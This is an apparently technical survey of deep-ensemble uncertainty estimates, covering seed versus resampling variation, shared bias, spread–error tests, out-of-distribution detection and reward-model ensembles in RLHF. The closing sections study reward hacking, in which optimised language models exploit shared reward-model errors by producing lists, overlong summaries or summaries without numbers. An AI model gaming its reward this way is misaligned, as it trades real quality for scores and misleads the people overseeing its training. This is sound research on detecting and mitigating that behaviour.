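The spread can reflect only what varied between the members. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, so the spread shows how much a forecast depends on the seed. The seed caused more disagreement than the choice of training examples did on four tasks where researchers compared the two. The spread doesn't reflect errors that all the members share, and these can be larger than the differences between members.

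### What each kind of ensemble varies

Suppose the true probability for an input is p, and member m predicts p + b + d_m, where b is an error that all the members share and d_m is that member's own error. The shared error shifts every member and the mean by the same amount, so it doesn't change the standard deviation. On input D, where the members' predictions range from 0.40 to 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.071 whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.95.

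A network can be wrong for at least five reasons. It may have had an unlucky seed. Its training set was a finite sample, and another sample would have produced a different network. Its type of model or training method may be unable to learn the true pattern. The data may contain a consistent error, such as a hospital mislabelling every image from one scanner. Or the data may be out of date. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give a similar list and argue that each existing method captures only part of it.

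| What differs between members | Seed | Finite sample | Type of model | Consistent data fault | Changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only (deep ensemble) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Seed and bootstrap sample | Yes | Approximately | No | No | No |
| Draw from a posterior | No | Yes, if the model and prior are right | No | No | No |
| Seed and design | Yes | No | Among the designs tried | No | No |
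| Seed and source of data | Yes | Yes | No | If the sources have different faults | If one source reflects the change |

Cross-validation belongs with bootstrapping, and Monte Carlo dropout is at best a rough form of posterior sampling.

Resampling can expose a few bad labels, because some samples leave them out, but it can't expose a fault throughout the collection. If every image from one scanner is mislabeled, those images are mislabeled in every bootstrap sample too.

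*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that disagreement between ensemble members involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. An input unlike the training data gives a large spread only if the members happen to extrapolate differently.

### How much comes from the seed

Jain and Bates investigated how much a deep ensemble misses by varying only the seed. Their target was the mutual information that exact Bayesian inference would give. For a large training set of n examples, they show that it is approximately

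I ≈ (1/2n) Σ_k σ_k² / p_k

where p_k is the true probability of class k. This is the weighted variance formula again, with σ_k²/n as the variance of the probability for class k. To find σ_k², one takes the gradient g_k of that probability with respect to the weights and computes g_kᵀF⁻¹g_k. The matrix F is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a single example determines the weights. Doubling the training data therefore halves the mutual information.

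The variance σ_k²/n is also roughly how much the predicted probability would vary if someone kept drawing new training sets and refitting the model. Jain and Bates use this to estimate the mutual information without a posterior. They give every training example a random weight, train a network on the weighted examples, and repeat with new weights. The mutual information of the resulting networks is their bootstrap estimate. An ordinary bootstrap sample would also work in theory, but random weights let each network train on all the examples. In a simulated logistic regression, 100 such fits gave nearly the same epistemic uncertainty as the exact posterior.

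With neural networks, the seed varies as well as the weighting, and the estimate splits into two parts. Suppose that several networks with different seeds learn from each weighted data set. Let q_j be the mean prediction of the networks trained on data set j, q̄ the mean of all the networks, and p_js the prediction of the network with seed s on data set j. Then

I = [H(q̄) − average H(q_j)] + [average H(q_j) − average H(p_js)]

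The first bracket, the resampling part, is the disagreement between data sets after averaging over seeds. The second, the seed part, is the disagreement between seeds within a data set. A deep ensemble also measures disagreement between seeds, but on the original data.

Jain and Bates compared these quantities on four classification tasks. They trained four networks on each of four weighted data sets for ImageNet, and ten networks on each of ten weighted data sets for each of the other three tasks. The ratios in the table are slopes of lines through the origin, fitted over the test inputs.

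| Task | Training | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | From scratch | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | New layers on a frozen pretrained network | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | Fine-tuned language model | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The part due to the seed was the larger one on every task. The deep ensemble's values were close to it but slightly lower, perhaps because uneven weights make a data set effectively smaller, which increases the seed's effect.

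The first column of ratios probably overstates the effect of resampling. Each q_j averages over only a few seeds, so the q_j would differ somewhat even if all the data sets were identical. When disagreement is small, this variation adds about 1/B to the ratio, where B is the number of seeds per data set. Subtracting 1/B (0.25 for ImageNet, 0.1 for the rest) leaves ratios of about 0.11, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.32.

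Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large samples. Their theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth, that the data can identify a single best setting of the weights, and that training finds it. Under these assumptions, every seed would lead to practically the same network, and nearly all the disagreement would come from resampling. The experiments showed the opposite, so the theorem doesn't apply to these networks and can't show that the seed part of their disagreement equals the Bayesian quantity. Jain and Bates concede that the assumptions look doubtful for deep networks. Their measurements, which don't depend on the theorem, do show that a deep ensemble ranks inputs much as the seed part of a far larger experiment does.

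### Whether seed variation is ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. Variation between seeds fits this description poorly, because averaging more networks removes the seeds' effect on the forecast without any new data. Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. Unlike the standard error, the spread does not shrink as members are added, so it is unclear how it relates to the uncertainty of a forecaster who uses only the mean.

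Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into equal groups and treated each group's mean as a single member. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero. With groups of 12, the variance between groups should be about a twelfth of the variance between single networks. Grouping the networks changes neither the training data nor what is known about the photographs, so the amount of disagreement depends on what one chooses to call a member.

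The best reply is that training with different seeds is a way to find out where the data don't determine the answer. If networks that fit the training data equally well disagree about an input, the data don't determine the answer there, and more data might. Jiménez and colleagues found in a simulation that seed variance shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples. On this view, averaging improves the forecast but doesn't show which answer is correct. This justifies treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance, but using it as a measure of ignorance also requires the seeds to produce the plausible answers in the right proportions.

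Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses problems with a known correct answer to show how far off the variance across members can be. A linear model with two weights might be trained on one example that involves only the first weight. Gradient descent learns the first weight and leaves the second at its starting value. On an input that uses both, the members differ only because their second weights started at different values. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance across members is α² times the square of the input's second component. A Bayesian calculation gives the same expression with the prior's standard deviation τ in place of α. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and doubling α quadruples the variance. Young tested the general formula on ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 training examples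 each, and the variances matched it with a median error of 1.9%.

In this example the members disagree about exactly what the data did not determine, which supports the reply above. But a setting of the training procedure determines how much they disagree.

In Young's other example, the members do not disagree. A hidden fair coin decides whether cases in region 1 have a 10% or a 90% chance of "yes". Cases in region 0 always have a 50% chance, and all the available data come from there, so they contain no information about the coin. For a new case in region 1, the true mutual information is 0.368. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks to make the best forecast over many repetitions of the problem, each with a fresh coin, and every member learned the best forecast, 0.5. The ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The networks' forecast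 was correct, but their agreement did not indicate how much they could have learned from observing region 1.

This collapse applies most directly to networks that learn from many simulated problems. Young considers the linear example closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, which learns once from one data set. The coin example also shows a gap in the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, because no amount of data from region 0 would reduce the uncertainty, but labels from region 1 would quickly remove it. Young separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from the kind that only different data can reduce, and a laboratory cannot tell from a large spread which data to collect.

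### Errors that all the members share

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated shared bias with a simulated curve. On the left the curve oscillates quickly and the data contain almost no noise, while on the right it is smooth and the data are noisy. They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks, each predicting a mean and a noise variance. All ten networks failed to follow the oscillations on the left, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to regularisation (the parts of training that favour simpler functions). Because the networks failed in much the same way, the spread of their predictions there was small.

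The error showed up as noise instead, because the variance that such a network learns is close to its average squared error. If the true curve is f, the network's mean is μ and the real noise has variance σ², that average is

σ² + (f − μ)²

For example, if the noise variance is 0.01 and the network's mean is off by 0.5, its predicted noise variance will be about 0.26. A user would conclude that the outcome is mostly chance, when a better model could predict it almost exactly.

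To measure how much of the variance the ensemble misses, Jiménez and colleagues simulated 20 new training sets and trained ten networks on each. As the reference, they used the variance across all 200 networks, which reflects both the seed and the sample. The table also gives the bias, the average deviation of the predictions from the true curve.

| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
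|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |

The deep ensemble's variance was 17% of the reference with 100 examples and 31% with 500. With 100 examples, its standard deviation, which is in the same units as the bias, was 0.084, well below the bias of 0.147.

Surprisingly, bootstrapping did no better than changing the seed. It can only reuse existing observations, and 100 points may include too few from the difficult region. The variances also differed a lot between the five runs, so the small gap between the two ensembles means little. Jain and Bates used bootstrapping to measure the effect of the sample. If bootstrapping understates that effect, their estimate of the seed's share is too high. The problem may be milder in their much larger data sets, but the part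 due to resampling was largest in their smallest one, which had 900 images of skin lesions.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users to check for bias on held-out data and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating them as lower bounds suits the deep ensemble here but not every method. In the same experiment with 100 examples, two approximations to Bayesian inference gave variances of 2.1 and 4.2, about 50 and 100 times the reference value.

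*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes how much follows from the argument about bias. It proves that if a model's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated, its dispersion cannot encode bias, but it argues that one can still trust such a model locally. This argument helps only someone who has reason to believe the model is calibrated in this sense, and agreement between the members is not such a reason.

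### Larger networks disagree less

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare an estimate with, because it depends on the learner as well as the data. Kirsch found that bigger networks disagree less, even though a learner that can choose from more functions should have more epistemic uncertainty.

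Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of the layers. Accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows how much higher the average mutual information was on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, than on digits, and how well mutual information separated the two.

| Width relative to the smallest | Gap in mutual information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
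| 1 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.835 |
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

Detection improved slightly even though the gap fell by almost half. The loss of disagreement did not worsen the ranking here, but a threshold chosen for small networks would miss many unfamiliar pictures if applied to large ones. However, Kirsch cites 2024 work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

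Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like the ensemble of ensembles described above. To test this, Kirsch took one wide network and learned ten selections of its weights that had to classify digits well and overlap little with each other. The ten sub-networks recovered much of the disagreement of a real ensemble. Kirsch calls this result consistent with the explanation but not proof of it. The theory of infinitely wide networks suggests a related explanation, since under suitable conditions every seed leads such a network to the same predictions.

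Members can also agree too much for reasons other than size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected objects, such as the roads in a city or the atoms in a molecule. Each layer mixes an object's information with that of its neighbours. In computer vision, a deep ensemble typically gives the actual outcomes about 20% more probability than a single network does. With graph networks, the improvement was below 1% on classification tasks and usually about 5% on regression tasks, with a maximum of 14%. Ensembles of ten did barely better than ensembles of five.

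The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds. An ensemble of five networks had a log loss of 2.39, compared with 2.51 for one network and 1.37 for a constant forecast. The ensemble's point predictions were better than the constant forecast's, with a typical error of 13.6 instead of 16.4, so the problem was overconfidence. Its uncertainty was low nearly everywhere, even far from the roads with training data. Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to the mixing between neighbours, which smooths out differences, and they derive an upper limit on the variance that depends on the graph.

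### Members that share a pretrained base

If all the members use the same pretrained network and differ only in the layers on top, none of them can use information that the network discards. For example, if the network turns a harmless lesion and a melanoma into almost the same list of numbers, every member will give both nearly the same probability of melanoma.

In the lesion experiment by Jain and Bates, a frozen network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and only two small layers on top were trained from scratch. The deep ensemble's values were 0.83 times the seed part, but every network on both sides of the comparison shared this frozen base, so the ratio can't measure any error in it. In the news task, fine-tuning could also change the base, but all the networks started from the same pretrained weights.

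Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from their survey that only ensembles of complete, separately trained networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates. The results of the ImageNet tests by Schweighofer and colleagues and the label-noise tests by Toure and Stephens, described earlier, are consistent with this.

### Remedies and their costs

Using different designs is the most direct way to vary the type of model. However, some designs will be less accurate and may cancel the gain from averaging, as happened to Kumar and colleagues on artistic renditions. Differences in accuracy also make the spread harder to interpret, since a large value may only mean that one member is poor at that kind of input.

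Resampling the training data adds variation between members that comes from the finite sample. Ordinary bootstrapping made the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues worse, but weighting the examples randomly avoids leaving any out. In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, bootstrapping gave slightly lower bias than the deep ensemble but didn't increase the variance. Separating the variation due to the seed from the variation due to resampling takes much more computation. Most of the experiments by Jain and Bates needed 100 networks for this instead of ten.

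Randomised priors deal with the arbitrary scale of seed variation. Young notes that the members of an ensemble can be true posterior samples if their starting weights come from the prior and training is anchored to those weights. In the example with two weights, this means setting α equal to τ. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to 2020 work by Pearce and colleagues, apply the idea to neural networks. Training penalises each network for moving its weights away from its own random anchor, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls every network towards zero. The user still has to choose the prior. If the pull towards the anchors is too strong, the networks keep disagreeing but fit the data less well.

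Kirsch's extraction of sub-networks needs no further full training runs, but its results are mixed. On pictures of digits and clothing, the predictive entropy of the ten sub-networks was worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures than the entropy of the single network they came from. For pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch skipped the step that averages over the areas of an image and treated each area as a member. With the ResNet models, the finest division, into 49 areas, gave better accuracy and log loss overall when the system kept only the inputs with low uncertainty, but its calibration was worse throughout.

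Wang and colleagues report the most encouraging figures. They compared 20 networks that learn from different shares of the hardest examples with a deep ensemble of 20, all trained on CIFAR-10.

| | Deep ensemble | Varied training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, house numbers | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| AUROC, clothing | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95.69% | 96.37% |

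Accuracy went up, and training five members took only about 5% longer than ordinary training. But Wang and colleagues also replaced mutual information with a measure based on probability intervals, so the new training method accounts for only part of the better detection. On CIFAR-100, detection reached 91.6% with either change alone and 92.5% with both.

Concentrating on hard examples might also backfire when labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples are hard too. When Wang and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, the AUROC for house numbers with five members fell from 96.6% to 88.9%, still above the 83.7% of an ordinary ensemble with intervals. The method can only imitate changes that resemble the hard cases already in the training set, so the members may still agree on wrong predictions for other changes.

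## How well the spread predicts errors in practice

Models can agree on a wrong answer, so the spread must be tested against outcomes to know how far to trust it on a particular task. Many studies test whether wrong labels are more common when the spread is larger, but this is a poor test because a well-calibrated mean already gives the chance of a wrong label. In experiments so far, using the spread as well as the mean has usually helped little in deciding which cases to defer or in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Averaging clearly helps with reward models, which score the outputs of language models, but the evidence is mixed on whether also penalizing disagreement helps further.

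### What the spread should predict

Inputs A and B both have a mean of 0.5, but their spreads are 0 and 0.283. Suppose the mean is calibrated at every level of spread, so that "yes" is the correct answer for half of all inputs like A and half of all inputs like B. The system will then be wrong half the time on both kinds of input, whichever label it picks. In general, if the mean is calibrated this way, the chance of a wrong label is one minus the mean probability of the chosen class, whatever the spread.

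The spread can correlate with wrong labels even if it adds no information beyond the mean, because it has more room to be large when the mean is near 0.5, where errors are most common. It adds information only if the mean's calibration depends on the spread. For example, forecasts of 0.8 might come true 80% of the time when the members agree but 70% of the time when they disagree. A fair test therefore compares inputs with the same mean.

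The spread should track the gap between the mean and the true probability. If one of the five members is right, the gap on B is 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on which one, and the gap on A is zero. The root mean square of the five possible gaps on B is 0.283, which is the spread.

Measuring this gap requires two independent labels per input. If the labels are y₁ and y₂, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the average of (y₁ − p̄)(y₂ − p̄) equals the average squared gap, because the chance variation in the two labels cancels. If one member is right on inputs like B, the two labels agree 66% of the time. The product is 0.25 when they agree and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0.08, which is s². On inputs like A, the labels agree half the time, so the product averages zero.

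The spread should also predict how far the mean would move with more data. Suppose someone considers the five members equally likely to be right and then sees one label. By Bayes' rule, the forecast for an identical input becomes p̄ + s²/p̄ after a "yes" and p̄ − s²/(1 − p̄) after a "no". The forecast moves to 0.66 or 0.34 on B, moves only to 0.51 or 0.49 on D, and stays at 0.50 on A.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026) tested a method that compares each new case with every training example, so that each comparison gives its own prediction. On 99 small data sets, they checked total and aleatoric uncertainty against wrong labels, but epistemic uncertainty against calibration error. They estimated calibration error by grouping predictions by probability and comparing each forecast with the frequency of the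 label in its group. With single decision trees as the underlying model, the epistemic estimate mostly rose with the calibration error.

This check is still too coarse to separate A from B. Both inputs have the same forecast, so they would fall into the same group and get the same calibration error. The check shows only whether members disagree more in the probability ranges where the forecasts are miscalibrated.

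### The spread–error test

Weather forecasters have a more direct test. They run a model M times, with M large, from slightly different starting conditions, and each run gives one possible temperature for tomorrow. In a good ensemble, the real temperature is exchangeable with the M predicted ones, so nobody could pick it out from the M + 1 values.

Suppose all these values vary independently around a common centre with variance τ². The real temperature then has an expected squared distance of τ² from the centre, and the mean of M members has one of τ²/M. The two deviations are independent, so the expected squared error of the mean is τ²(1 + 1/M). The variance across members with divisor M − 1 estimates τ² without bias. Over many forecasts, therefore,

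average squared error of the mean = ((M + 1)/M) × average variance

If five members predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, the variance is 2.5. Multiplying it by (M + 1)/M, where M is the number of members, gives an expected squared error of 3.0, or a typical error of 1.7 degrees. With 50 members the factor is only 1.02.

To run the test, one can sort past forecasts by their variance, divide them into equal groups, such as ten, and compare the average variance in each group, multiplied by (M + 1)/M, with the average squared error. Here M is the number of models. The averaging has to come before any square roots. If the error is larger than the adjusted variance, the models' predictions were too close together.

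Grouping predictions by variance matters because an ensemble's spread can match its error on average without predicting which days have larger errors. Suppose the typical error is 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on stormy ones, but the spread is always about 2.2 degrees. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the average variance is 2.2², which is also about 5. Grouping by variance would show that the error doesn't rise with the spread.

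Even if the true variance were the same every day, the predictions of a five-member ensemble would sometimes fall close together by chance. The group with the lowest variances would then seem to have too much error, and the group with the highest too little, so even a good small ensemble gives a flatter line than the formula suggests. One way to estimate the expected line is to treat one member as the truth, run the test on the others, and repeat this for each member.

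The test needs one change when each network predicts both a mean and a noise variance. The predicted means vary less than the outcome does because they leave out the noise, so the test must add the average noise variance. If the five temperature forecasts each have a noise variance of 9 and their spread contributes 3, the expected squared error is 9 + 3 = 12.

For a yes/no outcome, the same change has a surprising consequence. If the true probability is exchangeable with the members' probabilities, the average squared error of the mean forecast should equal the average of

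p̄(1 − p̄) + 2s²/(M − 1)

where s uses the divisor M. The second term is s²/2 with five members and shrinks to zero as members are added. With a large ensemble, the expected error depends on the mean alone. Comparing the spread with ordinary yes/no labels is therefore a weak test, whereas pairs of labels for the same input test it directly.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, show that a deep ensemble can fail badly when it predicts numbers. They trained five networks on points from a simulated curve, leaving out the middle 30% of the input range, and tested them on the whole range. The ensemble's average log loss was 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution. (The log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes.) If nearly all of the difference came from the gap, the typical error there was about 16 times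 the predicted standard deviation.

One way to score an uncertainty estimate is sparsification, which removes the most uncertain cases first and tracks the average error of the rest. The score is the area between the resulting curve and the best possible one, so lower is better. In a test of fitting a curve with varying noise, the deep ensemble scored 0.233, almost as good as the true distribution's 0.231. When the noise was constant, both scored 0.592, because ranking cases by noise can't help if the noise is the same everywhere.

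Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against rank correlation between uncertainty and error, because even the true distribution had values near zero. But the value of 0.028 they report for the curve with varying noise looks wrong. The noise on that curve has a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4, and a direct calculation gives a rank correlation of about 0.5. A value near zero is also hard to reconcile with the good sparsification score. The calculation does support a milder warning that even a perfect uncertainty estimate can have a rank correlation far below 1, because the size of each error depends partly on chance.

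### Deferring uncertain cases

If the goal of selective prediction is to minimize errors on the cases the system keeps, the mean prediction's confidence is the best score to use whenever the mean is calibrated at every level of spread. This fits the earlier result by Schweighofer and colleagues, in which the entropy of the mean did slightly better than mutual information.

Averaging can improve deferral even without using the spread. Belaid and colleagues measured how well total uncertainty ranked wrong predictions above right ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. For single decision trees and similar models, the median score was 0.23, and scores were negative on 29% of the data sets. With their averaging method, the mean score was 0.56, and 5% of scores were negative. Total uncertainty correlated at 0.98 with the aleatoric estimate, so disagreement between the models can't have contributed much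 to this result.

To test whether the spread helps on a particular task, one can fit two logistic regressions on held-out cases. Both predict whether the label is right, the first from the confidence of the averaged prediction alone and the second from that confidence and the spread. If the second is no better on new cases, the system can ignore the spread when deciding which cases to defer.

The answer changes if deferral brings in new information. If a second test could reveal which member is right, the chance of a wrong label would fall from 50% to 26% on B but stay at 50% on A. A clinic that can run only a few second tests should use them on cases like B, although ranking by the mean gives both kinds the same priority.

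### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many researchers expected disagreement to be most useful on unfamiliar inputs, where the shared training data constrain the members less. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), using ten ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were new or differently collected photographs of the same classes, and existing images with added blur or fog.

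Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a forecast as 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Under a version of the law of total variance for several classes, the ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of each class's probability across members, summed over the classes. As expected, this variance was higher on the unfamiliar images. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance was almost the same. The remaining differences were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

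The variance therefore adds almost no information about whether an image is unfamiliar once the members' average uncertainty is known. For example, if two images each have an average uncertainty of 0.3, a larger variance on one is hardly any evidence that it is the unfamiliar one. The ensemble flags unfamiliar images mainly because each network individually becomes less certain about them, which a single network can do too. This also helps explain why measures of total or aleatoric uncertainty usually beat epistemic ones in the later tests by Schweighofer and colleagues.

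Abe and colleagues also ran exact Bayesian inference on simpler models, where the variance stayed higher on unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment. Their result for deep ensembles is therefore evidence against treating the ensembles as posterior samples, but it does not settle whether a better set of members would add something. The unfamiliar images all belonged to known classes, so the result may not hold for objects that the networks have never seen.

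Instead of using the spread, one can directly measure how far an input lies from the training data. Some methods do this with a single network, for example by comparing the features it computes for a new image with those of the training images. Gillis and Trappenberg place several of these methods, which need much less computation than deep ensembles, in the top group for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

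### One larger network

A fair comparison should also include other ways to use the same resources. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score, summed over the classes, of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test images and about 0.210 on newly collected ones.

For each image, they then calculated how much each option improved the score over one small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across the familiar images and 0.76 across the new ones. These were about as high as expected between two equally accurate ensembles or two equally accurate single networks. By the ambiguity decomposition, the class variances add up to exactly the ensemble's improvement over its average member. So the images on which small networks disagree are largely the ones on which a bigger network does better.

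The spread is useful because it shows roughly where a better model would change the forecast. But this also means the improvement is not specific to ensembles.

Abe and colleagues next tested whether ensembles perform better on unfamiliar data than their accuracy on familiar data would suggest. They collected 137 networks of 32 designs for CIFAR-10 and 78 networks for ImageNet. When they plotted accuracy on unfamiliar images against accuracy on familiar ones, the single networks fell close to a line, and the ensembles fell on almost the same line. The ensembles showed no advantage in log loss or Brier score either. Mixing designs in one ensemble didn't change this, and neither did Monte Carlo dropout.

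Ensembles can still be a good choice despite these results. Abe and colleagues call them a reliable way to improve on a given network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Hofman and colleagues found that whether an ensemble is worthwhile also depends on the task, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it depends on the total number of parameters.

### Choosing which examples to label

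The spread should be better suited to choosing which examples to label, because the aim there is to find labels that would change the forecast. Total entropy also favours inputs that are merely noisy, so the spread should have the largest advantage over it when some inputs are much noisier than others.

The experiments described earlier partly support this. Mutual information beat total entropy on two of the three problems that Depeweg and colleagues used, but it had no advantage in the tests by Schweighofer and colleagues and did worse on pictures of clothing. These pictures have fairly clear labels, so most of the total entropy probably comes from what the networks have yet to learn. Subtracting the expected entropy would then remove useful information.

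*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of language reward models on bootstrap samples. The ensembles' uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors, and choosing the examples with the highest uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because the members were too similar, as all of them started from the same pretrained language model.

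### Penalising disagreement between reward models

A reward model gives a language model's response a score that should reflect how much people would like it. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that people prefer the second is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁))), so r₂ − r₁ is the logit of that probability.

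Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Both methods favour high scores, so they also favour responses that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, further optimisation raises the score but lowers the real quality, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

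Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This rule was compared with the plain mean and with the lowest score any member gives. The following example uses λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
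|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, −4 | 1.6 | −4 | −2.32 |

The plain mean ranks response 2 highest because one member gives it a very high score. Both cautious rules rank response 1 highest. The variance is 7.84 for both responses 2 and 3, so the penalty is the same whether one member scores a response far above or far below the others.

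The right value of λ, the weight on the variance, depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so keeping the same ranking would require halving λ. Training on pairs also allows each member's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a different constant, which would distort any comparison between members. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

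Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training pairs for much smaller reward models and to measure the real quality of the results. Each ensemble had five of the smaller models, trained with different seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In one study that sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of reward models improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from a single reward model. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score led to over-optimisation, but subtracting a variance penalty from the mean or using the lowest score did not. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small divergence penalty, weighted at 0.01, to prevent it. A single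 reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and found smaller benefits. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, so that they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. The table shows how often the best-of-n summary of an online post scored higher than one from the original language model, as judged by a second, larger reward model.

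| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 90% |

Going from shared to separate pretraining therefore helped more than going from a single model to an ensemble with shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the mean minus one standard deviation, which did slightly better than the plain mean for smaller models on the summaries. In general, though, the rules differed little and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it, so most of the benefit came from averaging and little from the measure of disagreement.

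### Errors that all the reward models share

Both the mean and the penalty fail when all the members overrate the same kind of response. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases after reinforcement learning with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. About half of a chat assistant's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

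People slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data. The reward models all learned this preference, and reinforcement learning then made the summaries far longer than any in the data. The reward models' scores still agreed on these summaries because they all extended the same pattern.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one training procedure and that the language model is trained optimally on their average. As the number of reward models n grows, the real quality approaches the quality obtained by training on the procedure's expected reward, with a difference of order 1/√n. This limit is the best possible result for that divergence penalty if the expected reward is correct, but if the expected reward is biased, the language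 model ends up optimising the bias.

The same work shows why a weak divergence penalty makes shared errors so harmful. Under the optimal language model, the probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is now the weight of the divergence penalty. If all members overrate one response by 0.5, its odds against a correctly scored response rise by a factor of 1.6 when λ = 1 and by a factor of 148 when λ = 0.1.

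### Newer penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the variance penalty from a worst-case argument. They imagine an opponent who can shift the distribution of possible rewards towards low values but pays a cost of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence for doing so. The opponent's best choice reweights each possible reward r by e^(−r/β). The resulting score is

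−β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the possible rewards. Expanding this for small disagreements gives the mean minus variance/(2β), and this is exact if the rewards follow a normal distribution. A very large β gives the plain mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest member's score. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the divergence penalty as β, so that nobody has to tune λ separately.

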